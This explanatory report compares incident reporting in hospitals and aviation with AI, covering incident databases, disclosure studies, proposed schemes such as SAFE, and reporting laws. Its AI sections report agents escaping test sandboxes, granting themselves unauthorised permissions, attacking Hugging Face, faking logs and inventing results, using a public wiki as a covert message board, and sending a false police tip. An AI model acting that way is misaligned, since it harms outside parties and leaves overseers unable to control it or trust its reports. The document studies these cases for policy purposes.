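The effect depends on how the near miss is described. In later work on hurricanes with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people relaxed after a near miss that seemed to show they could withstand a storm, but took more precautions if the account emphasized how close the damage had come. The accountants' mail administrator could truthfully write either "No client data reached an outsider" or "The assistant sent a client's tax return to a stranger, and it bounced only because he had mistyped his address." The second version is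 much more likely to make someone fix the assistant.

Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen found a similar pattern in US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007, where decisions had real consequences, unlike those in experiments. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warnings of serious danger.

### From reports to repairs

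A scheme that records few events could still make a workplace safer if people acted on them. In HHS OIG's 2012 study, 28 of the 40 reported events led to investigations, and five led to policy changes.

The inspectors published a follow-up in 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had recorded 94 of 266 harmful events. The inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11. The 2025 report included events that hospitals found by any kind of monitoring, so it does not show whether staff had become more willing to report since 2012.

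Hospitals underreported events even when the law required them to report. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals had reported only 5 of 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report to an outside body.

In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argued that health care has put its effort into forms, databases and categories and neglected the investigations that should follow. The summary published by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, includes the complaint that "We collect too much and do too little". Kaveh Shojania, a physician who studies patient safety, said in an interview with AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research, that physicians almost never file reports and that the wrong types of event tend to dominate.

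Collecting reports is also expensive. The Health Care Blog (2009) estimated that one American hospital spent $1.6 million a year on staff time for writing, reading and acting on reports. A similar calculation for the whole country came to $2.4 billion, about 50 times what AHRQ spent each year on patient safety research. The blog argued that most of this work produced no useful insight.

Defenders of reporting reply that it was never meant to measure how often things go wrong. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial published with Sari and colleagues' study, argued that the value of a scheme depends entirely on its purpose. A scheme that misses 95% of harmful incidents is a poor guide to their frequency, but one report can still reveal a hazard that nobody knew about. Administrators also told HHS OIG that their systems were worth keeping because people directly involved in an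 event can explain the circumstances in more detail than other methods provide.

*Opportunities for incident reporting* is a reply to Macrae from researchers who had analysed over 50,000 reports from primary care. It accepts that collecting more reports is not a worthwhile aim in itself, and proposes seeking reports from particular groups of staff instead.

The critics' case is strongest against schemes that mainly store and count reports, and weaker against ASRS, whose analysts read every report and issue alerts. But expert analysis and confidentiality do not guarantee results. A 2005 US law created a programme in which hospitals can share reports confidentially with patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across hospitals. In 2025, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concluded that these organisations had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally.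 Uncertainty about the law's protections made some hospitals reluctant to share data, and definitions of harm varied so widely that analysts struggled to combine events.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

In aviation, incident reports have led to repairs. After ASRS alerts, the FAA agreed to correct contradictory charts and Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint a marking. These cases do not show how many accidents the repairs prevented, because nobody can observe an accident that did not happen.

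It is hard to show that ASRS caused the long fall in US airline accidents since the 1970s. The timing fits, but other safety measures arrived in the same period. After the crash of TWA Flight 514, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. Airlines later added collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and training in how crews work together. Reports to NASA informed some of this training, which makes the effects even harder to separate. ASRS also covered the whole country from the start, so there is no similar group of US airlines without it to use as a comparison.

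The evidence from hospitals is no easier to interpret. All 189 hospitals that answered the 2012 survey had reporting systems, yet HHS OIG has found persistently high rates of harm over nearly 20 years. Harm might have been higher without the systems. A better test would introduce a scheme at some organisations before others and compare their accident rates. The researchers would have to count accidents from records that do not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

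## Which AI incidents are recorded now, and which escape the record?

Researchers can check a hospital's incident reports against patients' notes. The closest equivalent for AI is an agent's transcript, but the company that runs the agent keeps it, and outsiders seldom see it. Most public records of AI incidents therefore come from other sources, usually the news.

### Incidents that reach the news

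The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a research project whose editors catalogue cases from public sources. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, defines incidents as "harm events to individuals and society". In 2025 the database held 1,140 incidents, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that relies mainly on software. It was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, enough to match the AIID's entire collection in three and a half months. The difference probably reflects how the two collections work more than how often AI fails.

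Both depend on publicity, so an incident that a company discovers and fixes privately will not normally appear in either. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that AI developers and users reported too few of them.

Even a very public event can go unrecorded if nobody can identify the AI system that failed. On 5 August 2024, share prices plunged in Japan and the United States. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, cites the International Monetary Fund's view that the fall can be linked to algorithmic trading, and notes that it is missing from the existing incident database. Trading programs are not necessarily AI agents, but they present the same difficulty. A database entry requires somebody to name a system and say what it did wrong, and hundreds of programs may each have followed their instructions, as the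 accountants' two payment agents did.

### Seven disclosures out of 307

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors about events that matter to the business. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence) checked whether press-reported incidents in the AIID also appear in these companies' filings.

The database contained 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. The researchers matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of those 307. Most of the other incidents involved private companies, organisations the researchers could not identify with confidence, or people and groups that were not identifiable firms. For each matched incident, the researchers searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of significant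 events from the following 12 months.

| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without a proper description of the incident | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only seven incidents, or 2.3%, left a specific trace. The general language was often only loosely relevant. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, a warning about chatbot risks would put the incident in the third row, even if the warning never mentioned children. Of the 278 incidents in that row, only 84 had filings that covered both the technology and the type of harm.

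Most of the disclosed incidents had financial or legal consequences, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business. Severity had no detectable effect on whether an incident was disclosed, but with only seven disclosures the test could easily have missed an effect.

The low figure does not seem to come from careless searching. For 40 randomly chosen incidents without a specific disclosure, the researchers read every relevant filing in full and found no missed disclosures. They did not check press releases or calls with investors. They also do not claim that any company broke the law. A filing is supposed to cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a wrongful arrest or a dangerous chatbot answer may cost a large company very little.

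Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) explains. In May 2026 the parent company of a small US bank used this procedure to report that an unauthorised AI application had exposed customers' personal data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows*, it did so even though it expected no important effect on its finances.

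The study leaves out private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused some of the best-known incidents of 2026, were private during the period it covers, so it doesn't measure how openly they report.

### Reports from people who find a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it directly, without waiting for a journalist to cover it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems that AI developers, security organisations and incident databases use to accept such reports. Only three let reporters remain anonymous. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

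Suppose a researcher discovers that the accountants' assistant acts on text in mail from strangers. The fault may lie in the assistant, in the underlying AI model or in how the two interact, and competing assistants may have the same weakness. To alert every company that might be affected, the researcher would have to find each company's form and enter much the same information every time. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

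FLARE-AI, which they released in June 2026, is a single form meant to replace most of that work. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A reporter who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. For everyone else, the answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and the full form has up to 30. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to as many developers, security agencies and databases as they choose at once, in a format their software can read.

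By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of reports. This protects reporters and gives attackers no central store of unfixed weaknesses to steal. But unlike ASRS, FLARE-AI cannot compare a new report with earlier ones or phone the reporter, so the organisations that receive the reports have to do this. Security researchers tested early versions on flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether FLARE-AI increases reporting. They describe it as a tool for coordination, not for meeting legal duties.

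ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, has run a confidential channel for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972. On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the channel would explicitly cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. Unlike ASRS, which does not investigate, ECRI has clinical and engineering staff who investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

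A survey that ECRI published with the announcement suggests how much such a channel may miss. Of 124 respondents, mostly hospital staff responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The survey is small, and ECRI was promoting its own service. But the unsure group is a problem for any scheme that relies on people noticing mistakes, because a plausible error in an AI-written medical note looks much like a correct note.

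### What developers disclose

When agents misbehave during testing or inside an AI company, often only the developer can report it. The cybersecurity company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger had 59 incidents by 30 October 2026. Only 24% came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether two incidents involved the same weakness or whether an update has fixed it.

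A developer's failure to report any incidents is weak evidence that none occurred. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed agents escaping from test environments, and warned that other developers might have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

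Outside researchers can find more incidents if companies give them access. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI systems, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves permissions they should not have had, invented results and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

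METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. This makes the 44 cases more credible than a selection by a company's press office. Readers still can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody has published how many tasks the companies' agents carried out in the same period. METR also depended on four companies agreeing to take part.

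Employees are another possible source, since they may know about incidents that their company has decided not to publish. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects staff who report certain risks or breaches of the law, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. But legal protection after a disclosure is different from a confidential channel that keeps the employee's name from the employer.

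### Three dates for every incident

An agent incident has at least three important dates: when it happened, when someone detected it, and when the people affected were told. A record that gives only one of them can make a slow response look quick.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic. In July 2026, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while the company was testing it. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police objected to the delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

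The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, dealt with an incident much faster. In July, during a test in which agents tried to solve cybersecurity challenges, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet, which nobody had asked them to do. This activity began on 25 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. The paper describes the agents' attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm outside AISI.

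The table lists these two cases alongside two of OpenAI's. One is the Hugging Face attack, for which the sources are The Decoder and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). In the other, agents used a dormant German-language wiki and other public websites as a message board. The sources for that case are Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026).

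| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the operator knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents act against outside targets | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 5 August, from AISI's public report |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip | July | Late September | Early October, when Anthropic told the police |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From 9 July | At least a week after the agents first misbehaved | Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents publicly on 21 July |
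| OpenAI's agents write on the wiki | May | Weeks before the public did | 5 September, when OpenAI confirmed a report by Reuters |

The delays have different causes. Better monitoring might have found the false tip sooner, but it would not have made the wiki incident public, because OpenAI officials already knew about it. Hennis, citing Reuters, writes that they kept it quiet while dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. That figure includes both the time companies took to notice and the time they took to decide what to say, so it doesn't show which was the larger problem.

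Some incidents also lack a single date. Between May and August, another Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real US government website when it was supposed to practise on a copy of the form. Hoefer reports that none were processed and that the State Department said its systems were never compromised. The submissions could count as one incident that lasted for months or as 20 separate ones.

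AISI declared one security incident that covered 10 test runs and 19 unauthorised actions, and a database could record any of those three numbers. The number of runs is probably the most useful for estimating a failure rate, because AISI also published the total. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%.

Few AI incident records include a denominator like this. But the rate applies to specific cybersecurity challenges, which the agents attempted with safety filters off, and would probably be much lower for an assistant answering mail. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to AISI's report, as quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). A fair comparison of the two models would also need the number of runs each had.

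### What the law requires

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) points out that the public learned of recent agent incidents from researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that agents broke into. These incidents did not become public through mandatory reporting, although several jurisdictions already required it.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same words. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the definition's four branches require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in certain circumstances.

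The European Union's AI Act has two sets of duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models that are powerful enough for the EU to treat them as a systemic risk. Both concern a "serious incident", meaning one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

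- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that include channels for sharing incidents and near misses. Hoefer describes both steps, neither of which creates a legal duty like those in the states or the EU.

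| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | One of three kinds of actual harm, or deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent threat | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement for an imminent threat | Only if they meet the deception branch |
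| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | The same definition | 72 hours | The state, where an office called DIGIT monitors incidents | Only if they meet the deception branch |
| EU, Article 73 (for most high-risk systems, from December 2027) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority of the country where the incident happened | No |
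| EU, Article 55 and its code of practice (in force) | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | No |
| US federal process (begun October 2026) | Incidents involving advanced models; the voluntary practices define control incidents | "Immediately" for the task force; the practices are voluntary | Federal officials, including three security and standards agencies | Yes, in the voluntary practices |

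The New York deadline appears in the governor's December 2025 announcement of the law. California's 24-hour rule appears in the State Assembly's analyses of the bill.

Every fixed deadline in the table that has a stated starting point runs from discovery or awareness. Anthropic took about two months to find the false police tip. If the tip had been serious enough to report in California, Anthropic could still have met the 15-day limit. A company with weak monitoring will discover fewer incidents and discover them later, and these deadlines do not correct that.

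Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require a report to include little more than the date and a brief summary. In California, the report goes to the state but not necessarily to the public, as KQED points out. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary might mention a near miss, but developers don't have to list events in it.

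Smaller systems may fall outside these laws. SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations (Reason Foundation, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*), which only the largest models reach in training. Some of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for a similar approach. They argue that an agent's risk depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and that computing power measures none of these.

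They also point to models that anyone can download and run. If the accountants built their assistant on one of these, the model's developer would probably never see the incident, and New York's law would not require the accountants to report it.

### Why California and the EU treated the same attack differently

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators at a hearing that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office also said, in a statement quoted by Mission Local, that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

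The attack had not caused the injuries or enormous losses that three of the four branches require. That left deception. For a report to be compulsory under this branch, all of the following must be true:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- It did so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

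Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July. They thought the first was arguable because the agents had got past restrictions, but public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide it. METR's report on the attack, published in late August after Snow's statement, strengthens the case. According to Mission Local, the report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

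The law excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's description of the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment. As Arnold and Llerena note, it had not designed the test to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. The second condition is therefore arguably met.

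The third is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena doubted that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses. But agents that can break into another company while deceiving their own developer seem relevant to that risk. The law does not define how large an increase is "material", and a company deciding whether to report may not know enough to judge. Snow's reading is reasonable, but it depends on a vague phrase that no court has applied to these facts.

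OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI. The EU's threshold is lower in one important respect, since serious harm to property can be enough without 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model as a separate category and gives signatories five days to file a first report. A company could therefore reasonably decide that it had to report the same attack in the EU but not in California.

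The notification does not prove that EU law required it, because a cautious company may report an event it does not have to. The law probably did not require a report of the wiki incident. Hennis compares the incident with each of the four harms and finds that none clearly fits, though he presents this as his own inference, not a regulator's ruling. GovAI notes that even when a company reports an incident, EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

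### Does Article 73 assume a single system at fault?

The AI Act's definition refers to "an AI system", and Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established a causal link. On a quick reading, both provisions seem written for cases where one system caused the harm and one provider can explain it.

A bank might buy one agent to score loan applications and another, from a different company, to collect applicants' financial records. If the records agent often confused people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, it would attribute other people's debts to them. The scoring agent could then follow its rules correctly, and the bank would still refuse loans to many applicants from the same ethnic groups. This could breach laws against discrimination, which protect a fundamental right.

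The definition can cover this case because it includes harm to which a system leads "directly or indirectly". Those words don't require the scoring agent to be the only cause, or even to malfunction. Its provider must also report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even without proof of what went wrong. The claim that Article 73 covers only single-system failures is therefore too strong.

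Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but the records agent might not, in which case its provider would have no duty to report under Article 73, even though the agent's mistake started the problem. As Hennis explains, the bank would have to inform the scoring agent's provider first, because that provider can investigate its own system. But that provider's transcript would show only that the scoring agent calculated correctly from the figures it received.

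If both agents were high-risk, each provider would have to report the incident to the authority of the country where it happened, so an official could in principle put the two reports together. That would work only if both providers recognised that they had been part of the same incident, and if the reports contained enough detail to match. Any reports from the providers of the underlying models would go to the AI Office instead.

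## Who should run a confidential scheme for AI, and why would anyone report to it?

If the providers of the scoring agent and the records agent report the refused loans to different offices, nobody may notice that the two reports describe the same event. A confidential scheme could match the reports before removing the names, as ASRS does with two accounts of the same landing. But someone would have to run the scheme, and the providers would need a reason to report to it.

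Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices, which they use to compare systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care.

| Choice | Options | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning, or holding someone to account | ASRS collects reports for learning and leaves enforcement to the FAA |
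| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments | Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres all supply information on pesticides |
| Kind of incident | Safety, security or rights | Security incidents have generally gone to different authorities from safety incidents |
| How close to harm | Hazard, exposure, near miss or harm | Some nuclear and aviation systems appear to accept flaws as well as incidents |
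| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Mandatory reports from companies are usually open or confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | National nuclear bodies pass lessons of general use to an international system |

The study covers American systems and does not weigh their costs against their benefits, so it can't show that AI needs a scheme. It is more useful for showing what has gone wrong in other fields. In cybersecurity, for example, 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem for chemical spills, rail accidents and other emergencies by taking all the reports and forwarding each one to the right agency.

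A single point of contact would suit AI, because the person reporting often can't tell which company's component failed. But many people would still report to the company they dealt with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. An AI scheme would therefore need companies to forward reports, as airlines do for ASRS.

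### What SAFE would ask of its members

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed confidential scheme for AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting on behalf of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance had grown from about two dozen organisations to more than 120 in its first week, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

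The draft invites AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three, apart from near misses:

- An AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
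- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would have to report such an event even if nobody intended it. They would also have to report it if the agent had apparently believed it was in a simulation. The deadlines, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe them, are:

- **As soon as possible:** notify the organisations affected.
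- **72 hours:** notify customers of a credible exposure of their data.
- **Four business days:** send SAFE a first, confidential report.
- **30 days:** publish a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow.
- **90 days:** give an update on repairs.

SAFE would compare the reports, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend better ones. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that SAFE could publish tests and rules for detecting the same problem elsewhere. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September, so SAFE's terms may change and it has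 no results to judge.

SAFE would combine a confidential reporting scheme with something closer to an accident investigator. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software around an AI model is like a flight recorder, which experts could examine after an accident. Supporters present SAFE as a version of ASRS for AI, but ASRS does not examine flight recorders or investigate accidents. Adding investigation makes sense for agents, because their transcripts can show what a witness missed. But companies would take a much greater risk by reporting, because they would be handing over evidence that could be used against them.

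### Seven recommendations for governments

Six weeks after SAFE appeared, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the incident laws of US states and the European Union. They address many of the same issues as SAFE, but through legal duties instead of conditions of membership.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest provision in the SAFE draft |
|---|---|
| Make near misses part of mandatory reporting | Members report certain near misses |
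| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | An agent's belief that it was in a simulation is no excuse for not reporting |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | SAFE and its members analyse incidents together |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Members preserve records of identities and credentials |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Members preserve a set list of evidence |
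| Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | No formal safe harbour |
| Require plans for repairs, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | An update on repairs within 90 days, and shared recommendations |

The largest gaps are in investigation and safe harbours, which are rules that limit penalties or legal exposure for people who report in good faith. An industry alliance can ask its members to cooperate with an investigation, but it cannot compel a company that never joined or protect a member from a lawsuit.

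### An industry body or a public one?

An industry body can start quickly and already has people who understand the systems. One precedent is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in advanced models, threats to them and their dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the agreement led to concrete improvements in its first year but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

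Evidence is also split between industry groups. Hugging Face helped to draft SAFE, but OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, belongs to the Forum and had not joined the alliance. A private channel within either group would have had only one company's evidence, unless the other company volunteered its own.

In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues for a public role. He once flew into controlled airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to stay clear. He was willing to tell NASA because it could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the incident. He argues that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, yet its members would decide what counts as an incident and which evidence matters.

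Accascina compares this with the management of internet addresses. The United States began moving that work to a private-sector body in 1998, and he says the arrangement didn't gain international legitimacy until 2016. He suggests that bodies such as the OECD help define incidents and distribute the lessons, starting before all the details are settled in the pilot. He doesn't want governments to control SAFE or read its confidential reports.

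Several earlier proposals would have given governments the central role. Wei and Heim mention bills in the US Congress to create or explore a voluntary scheme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favoured reporting to an independent organisation, which could be a government agency or a professional association. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for mandatory reporting of national security threats from AI systems after their release. In Britain, a think tank wanted the technology ministry to build its own capacity to investigate incidents, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

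Congress has another bill to consider, the FRONTIER Act, on the oversight of advanced AI. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The final "R" in "FRONTIER" stands for "reporting".

Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid asking for reports if a large number of them would make it look bad. A public body that does not regulate AI would have less reason to avoid reports, and reporters would have less reason to fear it. It could still hire analysts from industry and give companies seats on an advisory committee, as ASRS does.

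NASA also receives the reports for C3RS, the US railways' scheme, but in 2022 only 23 of about 800 railway companies were taking part. Some had left because they thought it was ineffective. C3RS depends on agreements with employers, whereas a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's agreement. SAFE looks more like C3RS, because it is built around organisations that choose to join. A public host would be a better choice for AI, but it should accept reports from anyone, including people who work for companies that haven't joined.

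### A mandatory floor

The Frontier Model Forum wants mandatory reporting kept narrow, whereas GovAI thinks the present duties are already too narrow. The Forum also warns against voluntary schemes that trigger legal reporting duties, because companies would then share less.

There is some evidence that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Kesari, whose work Wei and Heim review, found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Companies may have protected data more carefully because they expected to have to report breaches. In states that closed a loophole for stolen encrypted data, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

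But vague reporting duties are easier to evade. The US road safety regulator's rules were unclear about which documents on defects car makers had to provide. Some car makers denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers, and one later recalled its vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified.

The two sides disagree less if the law requires a short report of a few recognisable events and leaves everything else to a voluntary scheme. A reasonable minimum would cover serious harm and any case in which an agent enters an outside organisation's system without permission, even if it does no damage. The duty should also apply during training and testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a law limited to released products could miss a similar attack.

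The first report could be brief, with the explanation to follow. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act already allows an incomplete initial report, and SAFE's deadlines work similarly. This answers the Forum's complaint that short deadlines can force companies to explain a failure before they understand it.

Laws that require reporting of failed attempts are harder to write. If the accountants' assistant tries to open a forbidden file and a safeguard stops it, the attempt may be worth studying, but a company could record thousands like it in a week. GovAI would make reporting mandatory for at least some near misses. Wei and Heim found agreement among researchers that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. A particular kind of near miss probably belongs in the voluntary scheme unless lawmakers can describe it clearly.

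Requiring companies to report some incidents need not discourage voluntary reports. If the law requires a company to report a break-in, the break-in itself should trigger that duty, whether or not the company has told a confidential scheme. The scheme should have no power to turn a voluntary report into a regulatory one, apart from narrow exceptions like those in aviation for crimes and accidents.

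### What a pilot gains and a company doesn't

A pilot who makes an honest mistake and reports it to NASA can avoid a fine or suspension. AI engineers have no equivalent licence to protect, and their company may face the most serious legal consequences. Customers could use the company's report in a lawsuit, and competitors could use it in advertising. Justin Philip Flores, who commented on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which agents had escaped from tests.

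Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against SAFE. Its supporters hope that the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats will be enough to get companies to report. But that information is mostly about attacks by outsiders, and a company may be much less eager to describe how its own agent broke into somebody else's computers.

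Legal protection seems to matter to potential reporters. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a court case. Survey answers don't always predict behavior, but American hospitals have also been reluctant to share data when the legal protection for it was uncertain.

The argument against a safe harbour is that it could leave victims without a remedy. Suppose the accountants' assistant sends a client's tax return to a stranger. If reporting the incident made the firm immune from suit, the client would have to bear any resulting loss.

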